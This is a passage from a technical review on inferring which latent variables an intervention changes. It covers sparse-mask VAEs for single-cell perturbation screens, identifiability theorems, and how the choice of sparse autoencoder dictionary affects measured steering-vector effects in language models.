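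The result also depends on conditions that a study of one steering vector would not meet. The mean correlation was 0.88 when the interventions together acted on all 15 latent variables, 0.71 when they acted on only seven, and 0.50 when they all acted on the same one. In a simulation with ten latent variables, sVAE+ scored 0.83 and the iVAE scored 0.53 when interventions targeted a fifth of the variables, but sVAE+ scored 0.57 and the iVAE 0.58 when they targeted half. In another simulation, with small shifts of 1 standard deviation, sVAE+, sVAE and iVAE all scored 0.78, so the mask gave no advantage.

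None of these simulations includes a downstream change, because the latent variables shift independently of one another. In the chain X₁ → X₂ → X₃, by contrast, adding 1 to X₁ changes the three variables by 1, 2 and −2. sVAE+ assumes that its latent variables are independent once the intervention is known, so they can't be X₁, X₂ and X₃. They can be the independent noise terms U₁, U₂ and U₃, of which the intervention shifts only U₁. sVAE+ can therefore identify a single target, but only by replacing X₂ with the part of X₂ that X₁ doesn't explain. A trained dictionary's coordinates are already fixed, so if three of them measured X₁, X₂ and X₃, a mask applied directly to their readings would mark all three as targets.

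Lopez and colleagues raise a similar concern about cells. A genetic change may act on one pathway at first, but feedback spreads the effect to others over the hours or days before anyone measures the RNA, so the measured shift may no longer be sparse. They suggest measuring at several times. For a language model, the equivalent would be to read features at several layers, starting as close to the steering layer as possible.

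Lopez and colleagues had no true targets for real cells, so they tested how well each model fitted interventions it had not seen. They froze the trained encoder and decoder and learned only the new shifts. In one screen of genetic changes, sVAE+ had an average negative log-likelihood of 775.3 per cell, compared with 776.3 for a plain VAE (lower is better). This small but consistent gain is little evidence that sVAE+ finds the right targets, because they set every entry of the new masks to 1 for this test so that the prior would not restrict the fit. In an earlier test on a large screen of chemicals, neither the iVAE nor the sVAE beat the plain VAE, which they attribute mainly to most of the chemicals having little effect.

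### Adding offsets to a basal state

An sVAE+ model treats a combination of two interventions as a third, unrelated intervention with its own mask and means. Until it has seen cells with that combination, it has no basis for predicting them. Bereket and Karaletsos (2023), in *Modelling Cellular Perturbations with the Sparse Additive Mechanism Shift Variational Autoencoder*, changed the structure so that interventions add up. Their model, SAMS-VAE, writes the latent state of a cell as

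z = zᵇ + Σ_t d_t (e_t ⊙ m_t).

The basal state zᵇ describes the cell as it would have been without any intervention. The number d_t is 1 if the cell received intervention t and 0 if not. The offset e_t is the shift that the intervention causes, m_t is its mask, and ⊙ multiplies them entry by entry. The priors are

zᵇ ~ Normal(0, I), e_t ~ Normal(0, βI), and each entry of m_t ~ Bernoulli(α), with α small.

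Suppose intervention A has the offset (2, −1, 0.7) and the mask (1, 0, 0), and B has the offset (0.4, 3, −1) and the mask (0, 0, 1). A cell with basal state (0.5, 0.3, −0.2) then moves to (2.5, 0.3, −0.2) under A and to (0.5, 0.3, −1.2) under B. Under both, it moves to (2.5, 0.3, −1.2), which the model can predict from cells that received only A or only B. The latent offsets add, but the effects on individual genes may not, because the decoder is nonlinear. The prediction fails when the interventions interact within the latent variables, as some pairs of genes probably do. Two steering vectors added at the same layer satisfy the additive assumption exactly for that layer's activations, but later layers can respond to the pair in ways that neither vector would produce alone.

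Splitting z into two parts makes the model harder to fit. Suppose that a cell's total on some latent variable is 3. If the current estimate of the offset is 2, the basal state should be 1, and if the estimate is 0, the basal state should be 3. The usual encoder sees only x, so it can't adjust its answer to the current estimate of the offset. Bereket and Karaletsos therefore feed the estimated total offset, zᵖ, into the encoder. They also let the estimate of each offset depend on its mask. Their correlated inference scheme is

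q = ∏_t q(m_t) q(e_t | m_t) × ∏_i q(z_iᵇ | x_i, z_iᵖ),

whereas the simpler scheme uses q(e_t) and q(z_iᵇ | x_i).

CPA-VAE, a baseline built to isolate the mask's contribution, is SAMS-VAE with every mask entry fixed at 1. A second baseline is a conditional VAE, which passes the list of interventions directly to the decoder and has neither offsets nor a mask.

### Accurate effects without reliable targets

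Bereket and Karaletsos proposed an elegant check that uses the average treatment effect. They draw a basal state from the prior, decode it once with an intervention and once with the control, and average the difference over many draws. For gene j this gives

ATE_j = E[x_j | do(d*), zᵇ] − E[x_j | do(d₀), zᵇ],

averaged over zᵇ and the estimated offsets and masks, where d* is the intervention and d₀ the control. Inside the model each simulated cell has both potential outcomes. For real cells they use the difference in mean expression between treated and control groups, and then calculate the correlation between the two sets of differences. The outcome is the expression of observed genes. No part of the check compares an estimated effect on a latent variable with a true one.

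They ran it with 100 latent variables on data from 118,461 cells, covering 722 interventions and 1,187 measured genes. For some models, they also tested whether the masks were biologically informative by training a classifier to predict a gene's known pathway from the mask of the intervention on that gene. Biologists had annotated 345 of the 722 interventions with pathways.

| Model | Inference | Log-likelihood bound | Pathway accuracy | Correlation of effects |
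|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional VAE | simple | −1766.1 | no mask | 0.765 |
| CPA-VAE | correlated basal state | −1756.6 | no mask | 0.571 |
| sVAE+ | simple | −1761.4 | 0.78 | 0.605 |
| SAMS-VAE | simple | −1757.7 | 0.68 | 0.302 |
| SAMS-VAE | fully correlated | −1756.3 | 0.89 | 0.765 |

The conditional VAE predicts effects as well as the best SAMS-VAE, although it has no mask and so infers no targets. A high correlation therefore doesn't show that the inferred targets are correct. In the example of the turned axes, an offset of (2, 0) with one target and an offset of (1.41, 1.41) with two targets can decode to exactly the same change in every gene. The two SAMS-VAE rows have the same structure and sparse prior, but the correlation falls from 0.765 to 0.302 with the simpler inference scheme. That weaker SAMS-VAE still has a much better likelihood than the conditional VAE, so a better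 overall fit doesn't imply more accurate effects.

Among the four tested versions of SAMS-VAE, those with more accurate effects also had masks that predicted pathways much better, evidently because better inference improved both. The pathway classifier uses the whole mask, though, so it succeeds if two genes in the same pathway get the same pattern of ones, whether or not any single latent variable corresponds to a biological process. The pathway score is therefore evidence that the masks group similar interventions together, but it doesn't establish that each mask lists the right targets.

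The data also did little to determine how sparse the masks should be. Bereket and Karaletsos tried 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 for α and found very similar likelihoods on validation data, so they chose 0.001 because they wanted sparse masks. With 100 latent variables, the expected number of targets under this prior is one for every ten interventions.

In their own simulation, each intervention targeted each of 15 latent variables with probability 0.1, and they fitted SAMS-VAE with α set to that true value. The estimated masks had too many ones, and adding data made them denser. The arithmetic is much the same as for sVAE+. Under a Bernoulli prior, turning on a mask entry lowers the training objective by log((1 − α)/α), which is 2.2 when α is 0.1, however many cells there are. Accounting for a shift of m again raises the objective by about m²/2 per cell. If we ignore the penalty from the offset's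 own prior, a shift of 0.30 is enough to justify a target with 50 cells, and a shift of 0.15 is enough with 200.

They could recover the true masks with F1 above 0.9, but only by making the prior stricter as the data grew, according to α = 10^(−9n/50) for n cells per intervention. At 200 cells α is 10⁻³⁶, and nobody could believe that interventions hit their targets that rarely. In effect, the prior lowers the log-probability by 0.41 per cell for each target, so a shift has to exceed about 0.9 to count, whatever the sample size. They chose the formula by adjusting the prior until the masks had the known density. For a steering vector, nobody knows the density in advance, and if nearly every feature shifts a little, the number of targets will depend on where the researcher sets the minimum shift. Stating that minimum explicitly, in the units of the readings, would be more straightforward.

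### Comparisons with simpler predictors

Bereket and Karaletsos used a screen with 105 interventions, applied alone and in 131 combinations. They trained models on the single interventions and varying shares of the combinations, then tested them on combinations left out of training. SAMS-VAE predicted these well, as expected from its structure, and sVAE+ could not. However, CPA-VAE was often within one standard deviation of SAMS-VAE, and the conditional VAE predicted average effects about as well. The benefit came mainly from sharing information between single and combined interventions, and the mask added little.

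The masked models have done worse in later tests. *GPO-VAE* (Baek, Park and colleagues, 2025) compared them with other models on three datasets, including one derived from the same large screen of leukaemia cells but with 8,563 genes. On that dataset, the correlation of effects was 0.64 for the conditional VAE, 0.57 for CPA-VAE, 0.43 for sVAE+ and 0.21 for SAMS-VAE. The conditional VAE also beat both sVAE+ and SAMS-VAE on the other two datasets. Baek and colleagues were proposing their own model and may have tuned it more carefully than the others. Their model also has a sparse mask, and it came first on all three datasets, so masks don't prevent accurate prediction. But SAMS-VAE's correlation fell from 0.765 to 0.21 when another team prepared the data and ran the model, so the earlier figure is weak support for any conclusion that relies on it.

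A more basic doubt is whether such predictions require latent variables at all. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared seven deep-learning models with some deliberately simple rules. Five were foundation models, trained on very large collections of cells. Another was CPA, the model that inspired CPA-VAE. For a pair of genes A and B, the simplest serious rule adds the two separate effects:

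predicted expression = (expression under A) + (expression under B) − (expression in control cells).

Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues trained the deep models on 100 single interventions and 62 pairs and tested them on 62 other pairs, repeating this with five random splits. Every deep model had a substantially larger error than the additive rule, which uses no data on pairs. They also tested whether the deep models could identify interactions between two genes, which the additive rule can't predict. They found 5,035 interactions among 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and a measured gene, and no deep model identified them better than a rule that always predicts no change from the control.

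For single interventions absent from the training data, none of the deep models tested consistently beat a linear model or the average over the training interventions. The most accurate method was a linear model that described each intervention using data from experiments on another cell line. Data from interventions helped much more than large amounts of data on ordinary cells.

They did not test sVAE+ or SAMS-VAE, and they tested CPA only on pairs, so the study doesn't show that the masked models would predict worse than the additive rule. Bereket and Karaletsos report that SAMS-VAE improved on that rule for some gene pairs with strong interactions but struggled with others. Even so, the comparison greatly weakens any argument that a model has found the correct targets because it predicts effects accurately. The additive rule has no latent variables and no mask, so if it predicts pairs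 well, another model's success on the same pairs is poor evidence that the model has found the processes on which the genes act.

Other comparisons mostly agree. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, found that a simple baseline outperformed the leading deep models, and *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* reports a similar result on four datasets. But some newer benchmarks use measures on which foundation models do better, and the review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* concludes that "the jury is still out".

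*Systema*, a framework for evaluating these predictions, includes a baseline that predicts the average of all treated cells whatever the intervention was. On ten datasets, simple averages like this one performed about as well as CPA and two other established models. This can happen if most interventions have an effect in common, such as stress, because the common effect alone can produce a high correlation. For example, if half of the variance in the effects across genes is common to every intervention and half is specific to each one, a model that predicts only the common part gets a correlation of 0.71. Steering experiments face the same risk, and subtracting the average effect of random vectors of the same size before calculating the correlation would remove much of the common part.

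Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* that predicting how cells respond to an intervention is hard partly because most variation between cells has nothing to do with the intervention. A model can fit the data well by describing this background variation and neglecting the intervention's effects, or by mixing the two. Their model, PerturbedVAE, has one block of latent variables for the background and another for responses to interventions. Training pulls the background variables of treated cells towards those of untreated cells, which leaves the response variables to account for what the intervention changed.

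In a language model, paired differences on fixed text are free of this background. Sparse shift autoencoders start from similar differences. Steering vectors are easy to produce, so an experimenter could supply the hundreds of varied interventions that these models seem to need. Some of the interventions could be known mixtures of two or three dictionary directions. Fitting one of these models to the resulting activations, without using the known mixtures, would test the mask directly, which the experiments on real cells could not do.

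## When sparsity identifies the changed variables

A masked model can fit its data well and still list the wrong targets. More data can sometimes correct the list, but no amount of data can distinguish two lists that predict exactly the same data. Identifiability theory describes when this happens. The evidence for it is mostly proofs and small simulations, with one attempt on a language model.

### What unlabelled samples leave open

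A model with parameters θ is identifiable if no other parameters produce the same distribution of data:

P_θ = P_θ′ implies θ = θ′.

Exact recovery is too strict a standard for latent variables, because the data don't determine their order or units. Lachapelle and colleagues therefore count a model as identified if each learned variable is a rescaled copy of one true variable. A weaker standard, linear identifiability, allows each learned variable to be a weighted sum of all the true ones. Finding an intervention's targets requires the stronger standard, because changing one true variable can change several mixed variables, which would then be wrongly counted as targets.

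Suppose the data are x = f(z), where f is an unknown invertible function and z consists of two independent variables. We can transform each variable to follow a standard normal distribution, rotate the pair by some angle, and then undo the transformation. This gives two new variables that are independent and have the same distributions as before, but each one mixes the original two. A decoder that reverses these steps and then applies f produces the same data. Different angles give different solutions, so no number of unlabelled samples can determine the true variables.

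The problem is easier if f is linear. Two independent uniform variables fill a square. If f rotates the square by 45 degrees, the new coordinates are dependent, because one can be extreme only when the other is near its middle value. A nonlinear f can mix the variables without producing this visible dependence. Normal variables don't show it even when f is linear, because rotating a standard normal distribution doesn't change it.

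Latent variables that influence one another add a further ambiguity. Von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023) point out in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* that a decoder can also include the causal relations. It can take independent noise terms as input, compute the causal variables from them, and then apply f.

### Sparse interventions with unknown targets

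Labels that say which intervention produced each sample add information, because the decoder has to stay the same while the distribution of z changes. Lachapelle and colleagues proved what labels and sparsity can achieve together. In the version without time, the latent variables are independent once the intervention a is known:

x = f(z) + noise, with p(z | a) = p(z₁ | a) × … × p(z_d | a).

The function f has to be smooth and invertible. Take normal latent variables with variance 1, mean 0 without an intervention and mean μᵃ under intervention a. Let Tₐ be the set of variables that a targets. If the learned model fits the data exactly, the theorem also requires the following:

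1. The interventions together shift the latent variables in d independent directions, so that the vectors μᵃ span ℝᵈ. This reduces the ambiguity to a linear mixture, and the fixed variances then leave only rotations and reflections.
2. The shifts that each intervention can cause span all combinations of its own targets. An intervention with two targets must therefore shift them in more than one proportion.
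3. The learned mask has no more ones than the true mask, ‖γ̂‖₀ ≤ ‖γ‖₀. In practice, one looks for the mask with the fewest ones that still fits the data.
4. For every variable i, there is a set S of interventions that have only i in common as a target, so that the intersection of Tₐ over all a in S is {i}.

The learned variables then match the true ones up to order and scale, and the learned mask has its ones in the right places.

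These conditions are demanding for a language model. Spanning ℝᵈ takes at least d interventions, so a dictionary of 16,384 features would need at least 16,384 different steering vectors. Such a dictionary also usually has more features than the activation has dimensions, so the map from features to activations isn't invertible without further restrictions on the features. The conditions may be stricter than necessary, though. When Lachapelle and colleagues simulated data that broke some of them, the sparsity penalty still brought the learned variables closer to the true ones in all but one case, although it helped less than when the conditions held.

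### What a rotation can hide

The example of the turned axes showed why a penalty can favour the true variables, and extending it shows how the penalty can also fail. We call its two interventions A and B and add a third, C, that shifts both variables by 2.

| Intervention | Shift on the true axes | Shift after a rotation by 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | (1.41, 1.41) |
| B | (0, 2) | (−1.41, 1.41) |
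| C | (2, 2) | (0, 2.83) |

Sparsity identifies the right axes with data from A and B, because any rotation that mixes the variables turns two nonzero shifts into four. It identifies the wrong axes with data from C alone, because the true axes need two nonzero shifts and the rotated axes need one. C then appears to have one target instead of two. Adding the data from A and B corrects the mistake, because the true axes then need four nonzero shifts and the rotated axes need five.

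The mistake with C would happen with any single intervention that has several targets. One can rotate a single shift onto one axis in any number of dimensions, so the sparsest description of one intervention always has one target. For a single steering vector, that description is that the vector acted on whatever property points in its direction, which is true but useless. Running the vector at several strengths doesn't help, because the resulting shifts, such as (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), all lie on the same line.

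Having as many interventions as variables may not be enough. For example, with three latent variables, the shifts could be (2, 2, 0), (2, 0, 2) and (0, 2, 2). Each variable is then the only common target of two interventions, and the true mask has six ones. Rotating the axes so that the first shift lies along the first axis and the second lies in the plane of the first two axes changes the shifts to (2.83, 0, 0), (1.41, 2.45, 0) and (1.41, 0.82, 2.31). These also have six nonzero entries, so sparsity doesn't distinguish the two descriptions. The theorem excludes this case because each intervention always shifts its two targets in the same proportion.

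Adding the shifts (2, −2, 0), (2, 0, −2) and (0, 2, −2) breaks the tie. The shifts now have 12 nonzero entries along the true axes and at least 13 along any other perpendicular axes. A steering study could similarly use several vectors that act on the same features in different proportions. sVAE+ may have recovered its simulated variables well for the same reason, even though each intervention caused a fixed shift. It had 80 training interventions for 15 variables, and a wrong rotation is unlikely to produce as many zeros as the true axes by chance.

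### Partial identification

In *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity*, Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues (2024) later studied which variables remain mixed when the interventions don't isolate every variable. They also removed the restriction to particular families of distributions. If the interventions vary enough, the learned version of variable i can contain variable j only if every intervention that targets i also targets j.

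Suppose one steering vector acts on refusal alone and another acts on both refusal and apology. Every vector that acts on apology also acts on refusal, so the learned apology variable may contain some refusal. But the first vector acts on refusal alone, so the learned refusal variable can't contain any apology. A third vector that acts on apology alone would separate the two completely.

A single intervention with a single target identifies that target. Lachapelle and colleagues illustrate this with a scene containing a remote-controlled robot, a ball and a tree, where the control acts only on the robot. One learned variable then contains only the robot's position, while the other two may be any mixture of all three positions. If an intervention had five targets, the five corresponding learned variables could each mix those targets but would contain none of the other variables. One steering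 vector could therefore at best reveal its targets as a group, and only if the shifts it caused varied in enough directions across contexts. A constant vector doesn't meet this condition at the steering layer, where it always causes the same shift.

An experiment with one vector can show that, for example, 40 features in an existing dictionary changed. But that number depends on the dictionary's axes, and the experiment can't show that those axes are the right ones.

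### When one variable depends on another

So far, the latent variables have been independent once the intervention is known. Now let z₁ influence z₂:

z₁ = e₁ and z₂ = 0.8z₁ + e₂,

where e₁ has variance 1 and e₂ has variance 0.36, so that both variables have variance 1. An intervention that raises z₁ by 1 also raises z₂ by 0.8. Both treatment effects are nonzero, but only one mechanism has changed, because the mean of z₂ for a given z₁ is still 0.8z₁. Subtracting what z₂ inherits from z₁ shows this:

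own shift of z₂ = τ₂ − 0.8τ₁ = 0.8 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.

If the intervention also raised z₂ directly by 0.5, τ₂ would be 1.3 and the same calculation would give 0.5. With many variables, the own shifts are δ = (I − B)τ, where B is the matrix of the variables' direct effects on one another. δ can be sparse even when τ isn't. For the chain with treatment effects 1, 2 and −2, the own shifts are 1, 0 and 0.

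The calculation is valid only if B is right, including the direction of each effect. If we wrongly assume that z₂ causes z₁, the slope is also 0.8, so z₂ appears to have shifted by 0.8 and z₁ by a further 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36. The wrong direction therefore requires two changed mechanisms instead of one. Perry and colleagues use this difference to find causal direction. Their Mechanism Shift Score counts how many conditional distributions differ between environments under each candidate graph, and they prefer the graph with the fewest differences. The method requires measured variables and data from several labeled environments.

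With a single pair of environments, counting changes can favor the wrong direction, much as the mask gave the wrong answer for intervention C. Suppose the intervention raises z₁ by 1 and also raises z₂ directly by 0.45, so that τ₂ is 1.25. Under the wrong direction, z₁'s own shift is 1 − 0.8 × 1.25 = 0, which leaves one change instead of the two needed under the right direction.

A hidden common cause is harder to deal with. Suppose the topic of a prompt, u, raises two features that don't affect each other, so that z₁ = u + e₁ and z₂ = u + e₂, where u, e₁ and e₂ are independent with variance 1. Across prompts, the slope of z₂ on z₁ is 0.5. A vector that raises only z₁ by 1 doesn't change z₂, but the calculation gives z₂ an own shift of 0 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.5 and wrongly identifies it as a target. Running every prompt with and without the vector removes this confounding from the estimated effect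 of the vector on each feature, but not from a slope estimated by comparing different prompts.

Imprecise readings cause a similar error. Adding noise with variance 0.25 to the reading of z₁ in the first example lowers the slope from 0.8 to 0.64, so z₂ appears to have its own shift of 0.16. Leakage can also distort the slope, because the reading of z₁ then contains part of another feature.

Paired runs allow a better estimate of the slope, by regressing the change in z₂ on the change in z₁ across prompts. The topic is the same in both runs, so its contribution cancels if it is additive. If z₁ rises by 0.5, 1 and 1.5 on three prompts while z₂ rises by 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2, the slope is 0.8 and the intercept, which estimates the direct effect on z₂, is 0. This method fails if the vector's direct effect on z₂ is largest on the prompts where z₁ changes most.

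When a language model processes fixed text, a feature at layer 16 can affect one at layer 20, but not the other way round. Steering at layer 16 leaves the weights unchanged, so the complete activations at that layer determine later features just as they did before. No later feature can therefore be a target, and any change in one is downstream. Conditioning on only one or two layer-16 features isn't enough to show this, because the rest of the activation also carries the steering vector's effect. Fine-tuning can change the weights above layer 16, so a feature at layer 20 may respond differently to the same layer-16 activations. In that case, the feature or something between the two layers would be a target.

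### Theorems for causally related latent variables

If z₁ and z₂ are latent, sparsity may fail to identify the changed variables even with one intervention on each. Zhang, Squires and colleagues (2023), in *Identifiability Guarantees for Causal Disentanglement from Soft Interventions*, give an example in which U₁ is standard normal and U₂ is U₁ plus standard normal noise. One intervention raises U₁ by 1, and another raises U₂ directly by 1. The same data can be described with V₁ = U₂ and V₂ = U₂ − U₁, in which case V₂ causes V₁ and U₁ is the noise.

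| Intervention | Changes in U₁ and U₂ | Target | Changes in V₁ and V₂ | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On U₁ | 1 and 1 | U₁ | 1 and 0 | V₁ |
| On U₂ | 0 and 1 | U₂ | 1 and 1 | V₂ |

Both descriptions fit the data with one target per intervention. But V₁ is the same variable as U₂, so the intervention on U₁ targets U₁ in one description and U₂ in the other. We therefore can't tell which description is right by counting targets.

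Zhang and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming linear interventional faithfulness. Roughly, this means that adding multiples of other variables can't cancel an intervention's effect on a variable directly downstream of its target. In a linear model, subtracting the contributions of a variable's parents always cancels the effect, as U₂ − U₁ does here, so the assumption requires nonlinear relations. They also need at least one soft intervention on every latent variable, which changes the variable's mechanism but may leave its parents' influence in place. The targets can be unknown and the samples unpaired, but f has to be a suitable polynomial. Under these conditions, the latent causal model can be recovered up to an equivalence class with unlimited data.

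The proofs by von Kügelgen and colleagues allow any smooth invertible f and don't restrict the form of the mechanisms, but they require perfect interventions, which remove the influence of a variable's parents. A soft intervention may change only a variable's noise term, in which case the independent noise terms explain the data as well as the causal variables do. For two latent variables, data without an intervention and data from one perfect intervention on each variable are enough, provided that the old and new mechanisms don't match by a special coincidence. For more than two, the proof needs two different perfect interventions on each variable, so at least 2d datasets for d variables, and one must know which two datasets share a target.

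Adding a steering vector is a soft intervention, because the feature's value still depends on the context. Overwriting a feature with random values drawn independently of the context would be closer to a perfect intervention. Even then, the theorem would guarantee recovery of each variable only up to an arbitrary, possibly nonlinear, rescaling. We could identify which mechanisms changed, but the size of a treatment effect would depend on the arbitrary scale.

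Von Kügelgen and colleagues tested their two-variable result in simulations with 50 different ways of generating the data. In most cases, the model with the right causal graph and intervention targets had the highest likelihood on held-out data. Only this model came close to recovering the true variables.

Jiang and Aragam (2023), in *Learning nonparametric latent causal graphs with unknown interventions*, focus on recovering the graph that connects the hidden variables. They show that for measurement models, in which the hidden variables generate the observed ones, this takes at most one intervention per hidden variable, even if the interventions' targets and the number of hidden variables are unknown.

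Lachapelle and colleagues assume that latent variables can influence one another only from one time step to the next. Under suitable conditions, sparse relations over time can identify all the variables without any intervention. This works, for example, if each variable affects its own next value and no two variables affect each other in both directions. A robot that kicks a ball meets this condition, but if the robot also follows the ball, the method can't separate their positions. If tokens are the time steps, refusal and apologetic wording could easily affect each other in both directions when a model writes its own text, since each may make the other more likely in the words that follow.

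| Work | Can the variables influence one another? | Data required |
|---|---|---|
| Lachapelle and colleagues | Only across time steps | Labelled interventions, possibly with several targets each, or sparse relations over time |
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes | At least one soft intervention with a single target on each variable |
| Von Kügelgen and colleagues | Yes | For two variables, one perfect intervention on each plus unaltered data; for more, a known pair of perfect interventions on each |
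| Jiang and Aragam | Yes | At most one intervention with an unknown target per hidden variable |
| Perry and colleagues | Yes, but someone must have measured them | Several labelled environments, each with few changed mechanisms |

Lachapelle and colleagues compare their theorem with others and note that those allowing causal relations within a time step also limit each intervention to one target. Their theorem allows several targets but no causal relations within a time step. Neither kind of theorem covers a steering vector that targets several features that influence one another within the same time step.

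### The conditions in real experiments

sVAE+ has difficulty with weak or narrow interventions and with indirect effects. Lopez and colleagues also acknowledge gaps between the theorem for sparse interventions and their data. Their model predicts RNA counts, but the proof covers only a continuous signal with added noise. Nobody can check on real data whether the interventions vary enough. Even if they do, the theorem doesn't specify how many samples are needed when the shifts are small.

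Aliee, Kapl and colleagues (2023) raise a related objection in *Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning for Disentangling Cellular Heterogeneity*. They doubt that biological mechanisms are independent of one another, since groups of genes overlap and a change in one pathway can affect others. If pathways only pass effects on to one another, a sparse mechanism shift is still possible, because the other changes are then downstream. The assumption fails if changing one mechanism alters another. Fine-tuning may well do this, because the same weights serve many features.

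### Relations among concepts in a language model

To subtract downstream changes, one needs estimates of how features affect one another. Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, tried to estimate such relations from a language model's activations. They write the activation at token t as a linear function of concepts z_t, which depend on concepts at earlier tokens and at the same token:

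x_t = A z_t

z_t = B₁z_(t−1) + B₂z_(t−2) + … + M z_t + ε_t

The matrices B₁, B₂ and so on contain the time-delayed relations, and M contains the instantaneous ones. If these matrices were correct and steering left them unchanged, one could calculate a concept's own shift at a token by taking its total shift and subtracting the part that comes from earlier tokens and from other concepts at the same token.

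Song and colleagues' identifiability result relies on sparse relations among concepts and uses no interventions. In the network of dependencies, none of a concept's neighbours may be linked to all its other neighbours. To identify the causal graph as well, concepts linked at the same token must also have different parents at earlier tokens. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus penalties on the absolute values of ε, B and M. The penalty on ε corresponds to a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak than the normal distribution. They chose it because normal noise would look the same after a rotation.

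The linear form makes the method practical in high dimensions. On simulated data with up to 1,024 dimensions, the learned concepts had a mean correlation of about 0.9 with the true ones. An earlier nonlinear method, IDOL, ran out of memory above 200 dimensions, and another, iCITRIS, couldn't go beyond 16.

Song and colleagues then trained their model on activations from Pythia-160M for 50 million tokens of text, allowing relations to reach back up to 20 tokens. In legal documents, the model linked a feature for "appeals" to a later feature for "affirmed". To measure how clearly such a relation stood out, they divided its coefficient by the standard deviation of all the coefficients. The result was 19.95 for their method and 0.54 for a regression on ordinary SAE readings. Part of this gap may come from the penalty, which reduces the standard deviation by pushing most coefficients towards zero.

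The identifiability result also doesn't cover the main examples. It requires an invertible A, so the number of concepts must equal the length of the model's activations, which is 768. Song and colleagues trained a version with 768 features, but their main examples come from one with 3,072.

It's also unclear whether the relations are causal inside the model. Pythia was reading documents that people had already written, and court decisions often mention the appeal before the word "affirmed". The two features would fire in that order even if the first had no effect on the second. One could test this by adding the direction of the "appeals" feature while the model reads a fixed text and checking whether the "affirmed" feature becomes more active at later tokens.

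## Choosing the set of features to measure

A feature effect is the difference between two readings, and a reading is defined only relative to a dictionary. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 73,728 features for the same layer of Gemma-2-2B that Chalnev and colleagues measured with 16,384. For the same vector and prompts, the larger dictionary would give more than four times as many effects. Even if both dictionaries had a feature labelled "refusal", the two features could change by different amounts, because each dictionary divides up the activation differently.

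The usual choice is an existing SAE, such as one from GemmaScope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 models. It needs no further training and covers a wide range of text. The alternative is to learn a dictionary from differences between activations, which seems to suit the task better because an intervention also produces such a difference. The choice depends partly on how well ordinary SAEs find the features a model uses.

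### Dictionaries with too few active features

Anyone who trains an SAE has to choose its L0, the average number of features that fire on an activation. A lower L0 gives simpler descriptions but worse reconstructions, and researchers have mostly treated the choice as a matter of taste. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a correct value and that an SAE trained below it mixes features that tend to occur together.

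For example, suppose refusal is the direction (1, 0) and apology is the direction (0, 1). Of ten activations, one contains only refusal, one contains only apology, four contain both and four contain neither. Each feature's reading is the dot product of its direction with the activation, and only the feature with the largest reading may fire.

| Activations | Squared error with the true directions | Squared error with (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) |
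|---|---|---|
| Refusal alone (1) | 0 | 0 |
| Apology alone (1) | 0 | 0.36 |
| Both (4) | 1 each | 0.04 each |
| Neither (4) | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 0.52 |

Training therefore favours the second dictionary, whose apology direction has a large refusal component. If two readings could be nonzero at once, the true directions would have no error. The mixed directions would still have an error of 0.36 on apology alone, because correcting it would require a negative reading for refusal.

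The mixed dictionary also misidentifies what an intervention changes. A text that apologises without refusing has activation (0, 1). Adding a pure refusal vector, (1, 0), raises the apology reading from 0.8 to 1.4. The refusal reading would be 1, but it stays at 0 because only the largest reading is kept. The vector therefore appears to have acted on apology and not on refusal.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same fault in simulations where they knew the true features. In one, five features each fired 40 per cent of the time, so two were active on average. They started an SAE at the correct dictionary and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. The SAE moved away from that dictionary, and four of its directions absorbed part of the fifth feature, with which they were correlated. When the correlations were negative, they absorbed a negative part instead. Negative correlations are common in language,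 so a direction for French poetry could end up containing a small negative component of a Harry Potter feature.

In a larger simulation with 50 features, 11 were active on average. An SAE trained with an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary limited to five active features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also proved that below the true L0, the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum of the error. Comparing SAEs by their reconstruction at a given sparsity can therefore rank the worse dictionary higher.

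Setting L0 too high does less damage than setting it too low. An SAE trained with an L0 of 18 still learned many correct directions, whereas an L0 of 5 affected every direction. The SAE recovered the features when L0 was lowered from 20 to 11 during training, but many remained wrong when L0 was raised from 2 to 11.

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, but it can be estimated indirectly. Directions that absorb parts of one another become less orthogonal, so one can look for the L0 that minimises the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of directions. In the simulations, the minimum fell at the true L0. In Gemma-2-2B, it fell where small sets of SAE features best predicted labelled concepts. This evidence suggests that most commonly used SAEs have an L0 that is too low. For someone choosing among several SAEs for one layer, the check takes little compute because it needs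 only their dictionaries.

### Good scores from poor dictionaries

An SAE with the correct L0 and the correct number of features can still miss most of the true features. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations with 100 dimensions from 3,200 random directions, about 20 of them active at a time. They gave four SAE designs the right dictionary size and the right L0. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest readings for every activation, recovered 43 per cent.

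The features they recovered were almost all among the most frequent ones. This matters when an intervention changes a rare property, such as refusal of one particular kind of request. If no coordinate represents that property, the change will be spread over coordinates that represent other properties, and it may not be apparent from a list of the largest effects.

The failure isn't universal. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of the 3,200 features, while BatchTopK, which fixes the number of active features only on average over a batch, recovered 3. A seemingly minor design difference can therefore have a large effect, which is a reason to find out how an existing SAE was built before relying on it.

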